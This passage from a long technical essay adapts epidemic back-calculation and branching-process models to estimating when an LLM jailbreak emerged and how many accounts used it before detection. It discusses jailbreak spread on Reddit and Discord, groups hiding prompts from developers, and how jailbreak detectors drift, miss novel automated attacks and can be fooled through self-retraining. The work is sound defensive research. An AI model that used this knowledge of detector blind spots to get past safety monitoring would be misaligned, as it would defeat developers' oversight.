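The estimated time between the first infection and the first sample averaged 46 days, with a standard deviation of 19.5 days. This put the first infection at about 4 August. By the time of the first sample, an estimated average of 159 people had caught the variant, with a standard deviation almost as large.

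Part of the calculation corrects for the fact that detected outbreaks are the ones that survived. Czuppon and colleagues assumed that each infected person infects 1.5 others on average, in which case about 42% of chains die out by chance. The chains that survive tend to be those that began with unusually many early infections. They are about 1.7 times as large on average as a calculation that includes the failed chains would suggest, a difference equal to about a week of growth. Jailbreaks that a developer notices have also survived, so an analyst who extrapolates the growth rate from later weeks straight back to a single account will tend to put the start too early.

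A simple version for jailbreaks needs only two numbers, the growth rate $r$ and the detection probability $P$. Suppose every adopter passes the technique to new accounts at a constant rate of $r$ per day and no chain dies out. Starting from one account, the number of adopters after $t$ days follows a geometric distribution with a mean of $e^{rt}$. Each adopter has a probability of $1-P$ of never coming to light. Averaging over the possible numbers of adopters gives the probability that, after $t$ days, the chain contains no account that the developer will ever detect:

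$$\frac{(1-P)\,e^{-rt}}{P+(1-P)\,e^{-rt}}$$

This falls to one half when $t=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{1-P}{P}$. The table gives the results for adoption that doubles every week.

| Detection probability | Median days from emergence to the first adoption by an account later detected | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 to 37 |
| 20% | 14 | 0 to 51 |
| 5% | 30 | 0 to 67 |
| 2% | 39 | 2 to 76 |

Back-calculation would miss these days even if it dated every detected adopter perfectly, and the detection delay adds more. A developer that believes it detects 20% of adopters but actually detects 2% will place the emergence date 25 days too late. The ranges are wide even though the calculation treats both $r$ and $P$ as known exactly.

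Collecting more detections narrows the range only partly. The developer can learn from later counts how large the chain became, but not whether the first few adopters passed the technique on quickly or slowly. In the same model, even if the developer knew the exact number of adopters on a later date, when there were hundreds, its 95% range for the emergence date would still run from 33 days before the median estimate to 17 days after it.

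### Simulating an outbreak until it matches the data

*Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to the first $N$ cases, because a single first case is weak evidence. It uses a branching process, a model in which each infected person independently infects a random number of others. The model's inputs are the average number of people each person infects, how much that number varies between people, the time between one infection and the next, the detection probability, and the distribution of the delay from infection to detection.

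Each simulated epidemic starts with one infected person. The program draws at random how many people that person infects and the date of each infection. For every infection, it also draws whether a doctor or laboratory will detect it and, if so, after how long. It repeats this for everyone newly infected and stops at the end of the day on which the $N$th detection occurs.

The simulated epidemic has a length but no calendar dates yet, so the researchers line up its $N$th case with the date of the real $N$th case and count back to the first infection. They keep the run only if its first infection comes before the first real case and its running total of cases never differs from the real total by more than 30% of $N$. They continue until they have 5,000 accepted runs, and the distribution of start dates among those runs is the estimate.

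An alternative is to simulate outbreaks from many possible start dates and keep the runs that match the data. For the Wuhan outbreak, this kept 3.5% of runs, compared with about 14% when the researchers first lined up the last simulated case with the last observed one.

| | Alpha in the UK | COVID-19 in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used | 406 | 3,072 |
| First known case | 20 September 2020 | 10 December 2019 |
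| People infected by each person, on average (assumed) | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Detection probability (assumed) | 1% | 15% |
| Average delay to detection (assumed) | 7.0 days | 6.5 days |
| First infection, median estimate | 21 August 2020 | 28 November 2019 |
| 95% range | 23 July to 5 September | 2 November to 9 December |

Alpha spread for about 30 days before anyone infected with it gave a sample that laboratories sequenced. The Wuhan epidemic went undetected for only about nine days, mainly because each infection was more likely to be detected. At Alpha's detection probability of 1%, about 100 people are infected for each one who is eventually detected, compared with about seven at Wuhan's 15%. The ranges for both emergence dates extend further into the past than towards the present, because some chains of transmission stay small for weeks before they grow quickly.

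The simulations also estimate how many infections had gone undetected. By the time the last of the 406 people in the Alpha data caught the variant, about 90,800 people had been infected, so the 406 were less than 0.5% of the total. That is about half the assumed detection probability of 1%, because many recent infections had not yet had time to become cases. In Wuhan the share was 5.3%, about a third of the assumed 15%.

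### How far to trust the dates

Jijón and colleagues first tried the method on simulated epidemics whose start dates they knew. The median estimates were within two or three days of the true dates, and were more often too early than too late. This tests the calculation more than the assumptions, because the same model generated the data. A real outbreak or jailbreak may spread in ways the model leaves out.

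Surprisingly, the ranges became wider when the researchers included more cases, because the second check on each run allows an error proportional to $N$. For Wuhan, the allowed error is 30% of 3,072, or about 920 cases, but only 169 of the patients had fallen ill by the end of December. The check would not reject a run with no cases in December, or one with 1,000. It therefore makes little use of the earliest cases, which hold most of the information about the start. A developer with a few dozen detections should require a closer match in the first weeks than in the later ones.

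The estimates agreed fairly well with those from genetic data, which are based on the number of mutations separating virus samples. For Alpha, the estimated first infection came about a week before the most recent common ancestor of the sampled viruses. This order is expected, because the sampled viruses may all descend from someone infected later. For Wuhan, the estimated first infection came about eight days after the date from an estimate that used genetic data. The Alpha comparison is not fully independent, because the figure of 1.9 infections per person came from the same genetic study.

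The estimated emergence date was later when the model assumed that each person infects more people, or that detection is more likely or faster, because the outbreak then needed less time to produce the observed cases. The average number infected and the detection probability had the largest effects, particularly for Alpha. The previous estimate for Alpha, 4 August, was 17 days earlier than the new one. When the researchers reran the old method with the new inputs, including 1.9 infections per person instead of 1.5, it gave nearly the same date as the new method, although it still used only the first sample. Most of the 17-day difference therefore came from the inputs, and the other 405 cases made little difference.

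Nobody appears to have published values for most of these inputs for jailbreaks. The average number of people each case infects would become the average number of accounts each adopter brings in, and the time between infections would become the time between an adopter's first use and the first use by the people they told. A developer might estimate both by tracing small changes in wording from account to account in stored traffic, but only for a technique that was spreading during the period the logs cover.

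### What one wrong record can do

Another method needs no model of transmission. Conservation biologists use the dates of a species' last sightings to estimate when it died out. If sightings were frequent until they stopped, the species probably died out soon after the last one, but if they had already become rare, it may have survived much longer. In 2021 Roberts, Rossman and Jarić reversed this reasoning to date the first case of COVID-19, and placed it between early October and mid-November 2019.

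Their case data were out of date. Jijón and colleagues repeated the analysis on corrected data, again using the first ten days with cases, and both the estimated date and its confidence interval changed greatly.

A single false detection can move the estimated start by many days. Suppose, for simplicity, that detections arrive at a steady rate, so the analyst places the start one average gap before the first detection. If a developer detects accounts on day 1 and on each day from 10 to 18, the average gap between these ten dates is 1.9 days and the estimated start is about day −1. A reviewer then finds that the account from day 1 was a false alarm, and the analyst replaces it with a detection on day 19 to keep ten dates. The average gap falls to one day, and the estimated start moves ten days later, to day 9.

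The branching process is less sensitive to an error in the date of the first case, but the error still shifts its estimate. An early report on the Wuhan outbreak listed a patient whose symptoms began on 2 December, eight days before the first case in the corrected data. The estimated start was about a week earlier with the old dataset than with the corrected one. Part of that difference probably arose because the old dataset was also much smaller. Cutting the corrected data off at the end of December moved the start two or three days earlier by itself. The eight-day error therefore accounts for perhaps four or five days of the shift.

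A developer can check for this problem by repeating the calculation without the first detection. The estimated emergence date will always move somewhat, because a genuine first detection is informative. If it moves by weeks, the estimate depends on one account, and a second reviewer should look at that account before anyone relies on the date.

### Which model fits a jailbreak

The best public evidence on how jailbreaks spread dates from 2022 and 2023. *Do Anything Now* compared the wording of 1,405 jailbreak prompts and sorted them into 131 groups of close variants. About nine groups in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, on two forums or websites, over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven forums or websites, and 208 days.

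Most techniques appeared first on Reddit, a public forum, or in Discord groups, which people join by invitation. They reached websites that collect prompts 23 days later on average. The best-known group of prompts, which included the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, first appeared in one Reddit community on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear in other communities about a month later.

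One group's technique took much longer to spread. Its members on Discord asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The group's first prompt dates from 3 April 2023. The technique reached websites 109 days later, on about 21 July, and Reddit after 142 days, on about 23 August.

This pattern combines the two models. A technique like this one passes between a few people for weeks or months, and then many users learn of it from a public page within a few days. If a developer fitted the common-source model to a burst of detections in late July, it could date the publication accurately but place the emergence more than three months too late.

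The developer can tell which phase the jailbreak is in from the timing of the detections. If 20 accounts adopt a jailbreak together and the mean delay is 10 days, the developer should detect about ten of them in the first week, five in the second and two or three in the third. In a growing chain, the weekly numbers rise. A handful of detections from one week could come from either phase, so the developer may have to wait two or three weeks to know which model to use.

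If the date of the jailbreak's first public post is known, it is better to split the data at that date. Jijón and colleagues stopped their Wuhan data on 19 January 2020, the day before officials first announced that the virus could pass between people, because their simulation cannot handle a rate of spread that changes partway through. A developer could likewise apply the branching process only to detections from before the post. Any genuine detection in that period also proves that the jailbreak was in use before the post, regardless of the statistical model used.

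The developer may detect no one during the private phase. Suppose ten members of a private group use a jailbreak and each has a detection hazard of 0.01 a day, which gives an average delay of 100 days. The chance that the developer catches none of them in 109 days is only about 1 in 50,000. If they are careful enough to lower the hazard to 0.001 a day, the chance is about one in three. Without any detections, the developer could not date the private phase, and the earliest date its data could support would be the publication date.

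The branching process also assumes that all cases belong to a single chain, which is why Jijón and colleagues advise against using it where travellers brought a virus into a country many times. Jailbreaks can break this assumption because two people can find the same simple one independently. If the developer treats their accounts as one chain, the estimated emergence date for the later discovery will be too early, possibly by months. Grouping accounts by exact wording reduces this risk, since two people are unlikely to write the same long prompt, but it may also split a real chain whose members edited the text.

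### Posts and first uses

The figures of 23, 109 and 142 days describe when people posted prompts, not when anyone first used them. People usually try a technique before recommending it, so the technique probably emerged no later than the first post.

The collection also has gaps. The researchers searched a public directory for Discord groups, examined the 20 largest that matched "ChatGPT", and kept the six with channels for sharing prompts. This excluded groups that did not advertise, which may have kept techniques private for longer than 142 days. When Piet and colleagues rechecked prompts that the collection marked as jailbreaks, they could confirm only about a third as universal, and many of the others were role-playing stories with a single purpose.

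Piet and colleagues set the start date of each jailbreak in their dataset as the day its vote total on a sharing website peaked, and discarded all earlier votes. That was a reasonable way to simulate when ordinary users would meet a popular prompt, but it would be a poor estimate of emergence because the people who voted before the peak already knew the technique.

The forums of 2026 are not a much better measure of use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines an archive of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. It reports a lot of interest in generative AI but little change in how most cybercriminals work, and concludes that other writers had overstated the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors. An analyst who measured adoption by the volume of discussion would probably overestimate it.

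A jailbreak can also be published in stages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a criminal posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum in March 2026 and by 21 June was selling a hacking product built on the same techniques. Forum readers could have adopted the techniques in the spring and the product's buyers in the summer, which would produce two bursts of use from one source. If the product sent its customers' requests through the seller's own accounts, the second burst would barely show in a count of accounts.

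To measure adoption directly, researchers need dated conversations that they can link to users, which few public collections contain. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined several collections and found that some had no dates and others covered periods too short to show change over time.

The most promising exception is the enlarged version of WildChat, Zhao and colleagues' collection of ChatGPT conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes a filtered set of 2.5 million of its conversations, dated from 9 March 2023 to 31 July 2025, with a code replacing each user's IP address.

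Nobody appears to have used this collection to test a dating method, but it would suit one. An analyst could pick a jailbreak that many people used and note its first appearance. Counting the new addresses that used it each week would give a real adoption curve, at least for this one service. The analyst could then hide most of the users, reveal a few after random delays as if a detector had caught them, and see whether the common-source model or the branching process gave the closer estimate of the true date of first use.

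The main difficulty would be telling users apart. The filtered set has 1.8 million addresses, with about 1.4 conversations per address. One person who used several addresses would look like several adopters, so the curve would rise too fast. The date of the jailbreak's first appearance would still be correct, because it does not depend on who sent it.

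## When the assumed delay is wrong or the detector changes

Back-calculation and the outbreak models in the previous section all take the delay distribution as an input, and a developer will have to estimate it from incomplete logs and old jailbreaks. HIV researchers faced a similar problem around 1990, when they had several careful estimates of the incubation period and their results depended heavily on which one they chose.

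### Equally good fits, different epidemics

Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1991), in *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period*, estimated the incubation distribution from three cohorts (groups of people followed over time) and got substantially different results. When they back-calculated from the reported AIDS counts, all three estimates fitted the counts equally well but implied quite different total numbers of infections. They concluded that the incubation period probably differs between populations. That limited the method's usefulness for drug users, heterosexuals and women, because nobody had precise incubation data for those groups.

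Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1992), in *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, added an incubation distribution that changed over time to allow for treatment. It fitted no better than the fixed ones, and the infection curves were again very different. They doubted that anyone could put meaningful error bounds on a back-calculated curve, and warned that the method might be "too unreliable to be used" without other evidence.

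In comments published with Bacchetti and colleagues' 1993 review of the method, two commentators accepted that the results were sensitive to the incubation distribution, but thought the reviewers too reluctant to judge which distributions were plausible. They suggested giving each of a few reasonable candidates a prior probability and updating it with the AIDS counts, though they conceded that the counts might contain little information. If two candidates fit the counts equally well, their relative probabilities don't change. The final answer then depends on the analyst's initial judgement, but at least it includes both possibilities. Another commentator expected more improvement from new data on recent infections than from better smoothing.

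*Back-calculating the incidence of infection of leprosy in a Bayesian framework* comes close to what the two commentators wanted by running the calculation 100 times, each time with a different plausible version of the delay, and merging the results. The researchers weighted all the runs equally because they expected them to fit the data equally well.

How much wider do the error bounds become? Gigli and Verdecchia (2000), in *Uncertainty of AIDS Incubation Time and Its Effects on Back-Calculation Estimates*, measured this for Italy. Their incubation distribution came from 898 people infected between 1982 and 1990. They drew 200 alternative versions of it, scattered around the best estimate in line with its margin of error, and repeated the back-calculation with them. The results for all Italian men include these:

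| Year of infection | Estimated infections | Standard error, delay treated as known | Standard error, delay treated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,617 | 83 | 331 |
| 1985 | 8,829 | 176 | 1,050 |
| 1988 | 6,767 | 182 | 627 |
| 1992 | 5,012 | 342 | 465 |

The error for 1985 grew sixfold, while the error for 1992 grew by about a third. Early infections are affected most because the calculation links them to diagnoses through the longest delays, which are the hardest to measure. This is a problem for dating a jailbreak, which depends on the early part of the curve.

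Gigli and Verdecchia nevertheless called the effect less dramatic than they had expected. In most of the smaller groups they studied, the standard error at most doubled, because random variation in the counts was already large. They also concluded that letting the delay depend on age added little uncertainty. That seems to understate the effect in the largest group, where uncertainty about the age effect alone raised the 1985 standard error from 176 to 704. A developer that fits separate delays for frequent and occasional users should expect a similar loss of precision.

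The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they varied different things. Gigli and Verdecchia varied the delay distribution within the margin of error of a single cohort, whereas Bacchetti and colleagues switched between cohorts. They also disagreed about the evidence, with Gigli and Verdecchia describing the cohort estimates from various countries as quite consistent. A developer that takes its delays from an old jailbreak is in effect using the wrong cohort, and the margin of error of the old measurements does not account for that mistake.

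### Why a wrong delay can fit perfectly

Exponential delays make the problem easy to see. Consider only the accounts that the developer will eventually detect. If the mean delay is $m$ days, the developer detects a fraction $1/m$ of the waiting accounts each day, so with $D$ detections a day there must be $mD$ accounts waiting. That number rises with each new adoption and falls with each detection. If $\lambda$ is the number of adoptions per day and $P$ is the detection probability, then

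$$P\lambda(t)=D(t)+m\,D'(t)$$

where $D'(t)$ is the rate at which daily detections are rising or falling. An analyst can put any value of $m$ into this formula and get an adoption curve that reproduces the detections exactly. The only check is that the curve must not contain negative numbers.

That check never catches a delay that is too short. If the true mean is $m$ and the analyst assumes a smaller value $m'$, the reconstructed curve is

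$$\frac{m'}{m}\times\text{true adoptions}+\left(1-\frac{m'}{m}\right)\times\text{detections}$$

with "true adoptions" again limited to accounts that the developer eventually detects. Both parts are positive, so the total is too. Every assumed mean from zero up to the true one fits perfectly.

Suppose 10 accounts a day adopt a jailbreak from a forum post. After 20 days the forum deletes the post and adoption stops, but the accounts that already adopted the jailbreak keep using it. The developer eventually detects all of these accounts, with a mean delay of 40 days. The table compares the true adoptions with those an analyst would reconstruct by assuming a mean delay of 10 days.

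| Day | Detections per day | True adoptions per day | Adoptions reconstructed with a 10-day mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both adoption curves total 200 accounts and imply exactly the same detections. But the reconstructed curve places 59% of the adoptions after the forum deleted the post. The developer would conclude that the deletion only slowed the jailbreak's spread, when the deletion had actually stopped it.

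A fall in detections can show that the assumed delay is too long. If the mean delay is 40 days, detections cannot halve in less than 28 days, because even if adoption stops completely, each undetected account is still as likely to be found on any given day. If detections halve within a week, the mean delay can't be much more than 10 days, unless the detector has got worse. This gives only an upper limit, since detections may also fall slowly because adoption is falling slowly. With a few dozen accounts, random variation makes even this limit imprecise.

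### The lag while a jailbreak is spreading

During steady growth the detections do not provide even an upper limit. If adoptions grow at a rate $r$ per day, then detections settle into growth at the same rate, so $D'=rD$. Putting this into the formula above gives

$$D(t)=\frac{P}{1+rm}\,\lambda(t)$$

Detections are a constant fraction of adoptions. (At the very start they grow faster than this. When use doubles every 7 days and the mean delay is 40 days, they come within 8% of the formula after three weeks.) The developer can read the growth rate from the detections, but their shape reveals neither $m$ nor $P$. If use doubles every 7 days, all three of these detectors produce about one detection for every ten adoptions:

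- one that catches 10% of accounts immediately
- one that catches 20% with a mean delay of 10 days
- one that catches 50% with a mean delay of 40 days

The developer's chart of detections would look the same with the first detector as with the third, even though the developer would probably think that the first is fast but misses many cases and that the third is slow but thorough.

Since both curves grow at the same rate, the detection curve is a copy of the adoption curve moved to a later date. The lag between them is the time $L$ it takes adoptions to grow by a factor of $(1+rm)/P$:

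$$L=\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(1+rm)}{r}$$

The first term comes from the accounts that never come to light and the second from the delay. For use that doubles every 7 days, $r$ is 0.099. The delay term is then 7 days for a mean delay of 10 days and 16 days for a mean delay of 40. The detection term is 23 days if $P$ is 10% and 47 days if it is 1%. Suppose detections reach ten a day on 1 June. The date when adoptions reached ten a day depends on which combination is right:

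| Detection probability | Mean delay | Lag | Adoptions reached ten a day on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 30 days | 2 May |
| 10% | 40 days | 39 days | 23 April |
| 1% | 10 days | 53 days | 9 April |
| 1% | 40 days | 63 days | 30 March |

Quadrupling the mean delay moves the date by only 9 days, because most of the accounts detected during rapid growth are recent adopters with short delays. Errors in the detection probability $P$ matter more, because each halving of $P$ adds exactly one doubling time to the lag. A tenfold error in $P$ moves the date by 23 days here, and would move it by 93 days for a jailbreak whose use doubles every 28 days. Measuring the detection probability may therefore improve the estimate more than measuring the delays carefully.

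In practice one mistake often affects both terms. With the detection hazard $h$ and stopping rate $s$ used earlier, $P=h/(h+s)$ and $m=1/(h+s)$, so the fraction in the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{P}{1+rm}=\frac{h}{h+s+r}$$

If the true $h$ is half what the developer believes, this fraction falls by less than half, so the estimated date is too late by less than one doubling time. This error is tolerable for a fast-spreading jailbreak. But for a new kind of jailbreak, the developer may have overestimated $h$ by a factor of ten or more.

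These problems matter for dating the jailbreak, but someone who only wants to forecast detections can ignore them. In *Back-Calculation*, Bacchetti attributes the method's uncertainty mainly to its inputs and notes that simply extending the trend in diagnoses may predict new cases as well or better. In the example, next week's detections will be about twice this week's whatever $m$ and $P$ are, as long as growth continues.

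### When the delay depends on the date

HIV researchers also had to deal with an incubation period that changed partway through the epidemic. In 1987 doctors began to prescribe zidovudine, the first drug against HIV, which lengthened the delay between infection and AIDS. In the same year the CDC widened its definition of AIDS to include conditions such as severe weight loss and dementia caused by HIV. This shortened the delay because doctors could report some patients earlier, and it also let them report others whom they would not have reported at all.

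Both changes depended on the calendar, not on when a person had caught the virus. Someone infected in 1982 faced the old chance of an AIDS diagnosis until 1987 and a new one afterwards. A detector update has the same effect on jailbreak users. If $h_k$ is the detection hazard on day $k$, the probability that the developer detects an account on day $t$, given that it adopted the jailbreak on day $s$, is

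$$f_{s,t}=h_t\prod_{k=s}^{t-1}(1-h_k)$$

The product is the probability that the account was not detected on any earlier day. In the convolution, $f_{s,t}$ replaces $f_{t-s}$, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

An analyst who ignores a detector update can infer a wave of adoption that never happened. Suppose 10 accounts a day have been adopting a jailbreak for well over a year, none of them stop using it, and the hazard of detection is 0.02 a day. The mean delay from adoption to detection is then 50 days, so about 500 accounts are waiting to be detected, and the developer detects 10 a day. On 1 June, an update raises the hazard to 0.1. Adoption stays at 10 accounts a day, but detections jump to 50 a day and then fall back to 10 over the next few weeks as the number of waiting accounts falls from 500 to 100.

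An analyst who applies the new 10-day delay to the whole series will reconstruct 10 adoptions a day throughout, plus 400 extra on 1 June, the day of the update. Those 400 are earlier adopters whom the better detector has found. The reconstructed curve fits the counts perfectly, so the analyst can't see the error from the data. Applying the old 50-day delay instead gives a larger burst of 2,000 accounts, followed by about four weeks of negative adoptions. A program that doesn't allow negative numbers would fit those counts badly, so the analyst could at least see that something was wrong.

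A developer could give each version of its detector its own effort factor, like those in the leprosy study. The study estimated all six of its factors from the case counts by assuming that infections change only gradually, so any sudden jump in diagnoses had to come from a change in effort. But jailbreak adoption can jump when someone publishes a prompt, so an analyst cannot attribute every jump in detections to the detector.

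Bacchetti and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to estimate changes in the incubation period from AIDS counts. Their results depended very heavily on the incubation distribution they started from. A developer is better placed because it knows when it released each update. It should use those dates and measure the hazard of each version with test accounts, instead of estimating either from the detections.

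A second type of data, such as AIDS diagnoses, can also help. Some people learn that they have HIV only when they fall ill with AIDS, and their number indicates how many infections testing has missed. *Estimating the incidence and diagnosed proportion of HIV infections in Japan* used this to estimate both new infections and the yearly probability of diagnosis. That probability rose from less than 10% before 2000 to 15.6% in 2013–2017, while infections peaked at about 1,972 a year in 2005–2008 and then fell to 1,179. The general pattern held for median incubation periods from 7.5 to 12.3 years, though the latest estimate for men ranged from 1,015 to 1,363. Jailbreak use has no equivalent of AIDS that reveals missed cases, so a developer has no such natural check on its detector.

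### How quickly a detector falls behind

The hazard of detection changes even if nobody updates the detector, because the jailbreaks change. In the best measurement of this effect, Piet and colleagues' detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

To get a realistic mixture of techniques over time, the researchers recovered the votes for 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the sharing website. They then simulated ten uses a day by two types of user. Novices chose a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its total votes, while experienced users' choices depended on how fast each jailbreak was gaining votes. Each simulated use was equally likely to come from either type. This produced about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreak prompts in the collection, and the other 900 came mostly from forums and prompt-sharing sites. They gave almost every prompt its own harmful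 request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

They compared the fixed detector, a small language model, with a copy that they retrained every week on its own verdicts. With a limit of one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, the results were:

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, whole test | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
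| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Weekly retraining with correct human labels also caught 99.7%. But the method did no better than a fixed detector when the researchers gave the model only one week of labelled data and retrained it every two months.

The rise to 5.5% is less precise than it looks. The researchers averaged their figures over 28 days, a period with roughly 360 jailbreak prompts, so 5.5% is about 20 missed prompts. One or two popular techniques could account for all of them. The timing of the rise also depends partly on the simulation, which introduces each jailbreak from the website on the day its votes peaked.

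The delay for a particular jailbreak depends on how often the detector misses that jailbreak, and the average miss rate is a poor guide to this. An average of 5.5% would hardly matter for dating if each use had an independent 94.5% chance of detection, because only 0.3% of accounts would get past the detector twice. But when Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught only 9% of the prompts of one kind and 12% of the other. For an account with two uses a day, a drop in the detection rate from 94.5% to 9% would lengthen the mean delay from about half a day to more than five days. The delay would be even longer if people kept pasting text that had already escaped detection.

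Retraining a detector on its own labels could make this worse. If the detector labels a new jailbreak harmless, the prompt enters the next week's training data as an example of harmless text. The hazard for that jailbreak might then fall each week while the average miss rate stayed low.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system to find new techniques. It looks for conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer, replaces the user's request with each of ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the same wrapping text gets harmful answers to those. It caught 40% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 59% of the other, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. It raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, which is too many for automatic retraining but acceptable for alerting analysts. The analysts could then add the new technique to the main detector's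 training data, after which the developer might detect most of the technique's existing users within a few days.

### Sweeps

A sweep is a search or detector update that reveals many existing users of a jailbreak at nearly the same time. In the extreme case, the detector cannot recognise a jailbreak until an update on 1 June, which catches all 300 accounts that use it. The detection dates would be the same whether the accounts all adopted the jailbreak in the last week of May or one by one over the previous year.

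In the formula for $f_{s,t}$, the hazard is 0 on every day before the sweep and 1 on the day of the sweep. The probability of detection on 1 June is therefore 1 for every adoption date, so the likelihood does not depend on the adoption dates. From the detections we can tell only that 300 accounts had adopted the jailbreak by 1 June. Better smoothing or more accounts would not help us recover when they adopted it.

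Back-calculation software will still produce a curve, but its dates will come entirely from the assumed delay. If the analyst assumes exponential delays, the best fit puts all 300 adoptions on 1 June. If the analyst assumes that detection takes three flags and 30 days on average, the best fit puts them around 12 May, because 20 days is the most likely delay under that distribution.

A sharp spike fits any ordinary delay distribution badly, so an analyst comparing fitted with actual detections should notice the problem. The sweep is harder to spot if the developer dates each detection by when a reviewer confirmed the account. If reviewers confirm 15 accounts a day, the 300 detections would spread over 20 days and could look like a natural wave of use. This is another reason to date detections by the original flag.

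HIV surveillance had a similar sweep in 1985, when the antibody test became available and people infected at any time in the preceding years could be diagnosed for the first time. *Characterizing trends in HIV infection among men who have sex with men*, an Australian study, adjusts for this "ramp-up period" using AIDS diagnoses, which doctors could make before the test existed. In its simulations, the AIDS series ends in 1997, when effective drugs meant that the earlier relationship between infection and illness no longer held.

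Most sweeps will be partial, because the old detector will have caught a few users before the update and the new one will miss some. An analyst can represent this with a low hazard before the sweep, a very high hazard, such as 0.8, on the day of the sweep, and a moderate hazard afterward. The earlier detections, however few, then give information about the jailbreak's age.

Suppose the old detector had a hazard of 0.01 a day, adoption was steady, and nobody stopped. The sweep catches 80% of the remaining users and finds 300 accounts, so 375 were waiting. The number of earlier detections depends on how long the jailbreak had been spreading:

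| Days of adoption before the sweep | Adoptions per day | Detected before the sweep | Found by the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.5 | 59 | 300 |
| 120 | 5.4 | 269 | 300 |
| 365 | 3.9 | 1,030 | 300 |

A developer with 59 earlier detections could conclude that the jailbreak was about a month old. But if the old hazard was 0.005, the same counts would put its age at 60 days. If the sweep caught only 40% of the remaining users instead of 80%, the jailbreak would be about 15 days old. To date a jailbreak from a partial sweep, the developer therefore has to know how well both detectors worked on that technique.

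The developer could estimate the sweep's coverage by searching the same traffic with a second, unrelated detector. If the second detector finds 250 users and the sweep had caught 200 of them, the estimated coverage is 80%. This assumes that users the sweep missed are no harder for the second detector to find. Piet and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. Their second system caught 95.9% of all jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, but only 75% of those the main detector had missed. The developer would therefore tend to overestimate coverage and underestimate how many users remain hidden.

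A sweep of 30 days of stored traffic also misses anyone who stopped using the jailbreak before that period, and the earliest adopters have had the most time to stop. The accounts it finds will therefore tend to have adopted the jailbreak later than its users as a whole, and an emergence date based on them will tend to be too late.

Regular searches are much more useful than a single one. If a developer searches all its traffic every week with the same detector and catches 80% of active users each time, it will find 80% of new adopters in the first search after they adopt, 16% in the second and 3% in the third. Back-calculation works well with such a short, well-defined delay. The first search with a new detector is an exception, because it also finds users whom earlier detectors could not recognise.

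A developer should therefore record which detector found each account, and whether through routine monitoring or a sweep. The developer can then back-calculate from the routine detections before and after the sweep, using the hazard that applied at the time. For accounts found in the sweep, the detection date is only the latest possible date of adoption.

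## Using signs of how long an account has been active

When a sweep catches hundreds of accounts on one day, their detection dates can't be used to tell who adopted the jailbreak in March and who adopted it in April. But the accounts may differ in ways that depend on how long each person has been using it. HIV researchers had a similar difficulty with patients, and from the 1990s they began using more of what doctors recorded at diagnosis, which made their results depend less on an assumed incubation period.

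### Two dates instead of one

The earliest estimates used only the dates of AIDS diagnoses. According to Brizzi (2018), in *Estimating HIV incidence from multiple sources of data*, researchers then added the date of the first positive HIV test, at first only for people who later developed AIDS and eventually for everyone who tested positive. Cui and Becker (2000), in *Estimating HIV incidence using dates of both HIV and AIDS diagnoses*, used whichever date came first for each person. With Australian data, this made the estimates for recent years far more precise, because few people develop AIDS soon after infection, but a test can detect the virus within months.

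The extra date also created a new problem. If positive tests double in a year, researchers can't tell from the dates whether infections rose or more people got tested.

### Adding the CD4 count

The CD4 count is the number of a certain type of immune cell in a fixed volume of blood. Without treatment, it falls over the years after infection, so a low count at diagnosis usually means an old infection. *Estimating Trends in Incidence, Time-to-Diagnosis and Undiagnosed Prevalence* (Birrell, 2012) used CD4 counts to separate changes in infection from changes in testing.

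The model divides undiagnosed people into four stages by CD4 count (at least 500, 350 to 499, 200 to 349, and below 200). AIDS follows the fourth stage, and the model assumes doctors always diagnose it. Every quarter, an undiagnosed person either receives a diagnosis, stays in the same stage, or moves to the next one.

Let $U_{k,t}$ be the expected number of undiagnosed people in stage $k$ at the end of quarter $t$, $d_{k,t}$ the probability that one of them receives a diagnosis during that quarter, and $\rho_k$ the probability that a person who does not will move on to the next stage. Then

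$$U_{k,t}=(1-d_{k,t})(1-\rho_k)\,U_{k,t-1}+(1-d_{k-1,t})\,\rho_{k-1}\,U_{k-1,t-1}$$

The first term counts people who stayed in the stage, and the second counts those who arrived from the stage before. For stage 1, the new infections $\lambda_t$ take the place of the second term. The expected diagnoses are

$$\mu_{k,t}=d_{k,t}\,U_{k,t-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^{A}_t=(1-d_{4,t})\,\rho_4\,U_{4,t-1}$$

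where $\mu_{k,t}$ is for HIV diagnoses in stage $k$ and $\mu^A_t$ is for people who reach AIDS undiagnosed.

The likelihood has three parts. The total number of HIV diagnoses, $y^H_t$, and the number of AIDS diagnoses, $y^A_t$, are Poisson variables, as in the older method. The new part compares the stages of the people diagnosed with the shares that the model predicts:

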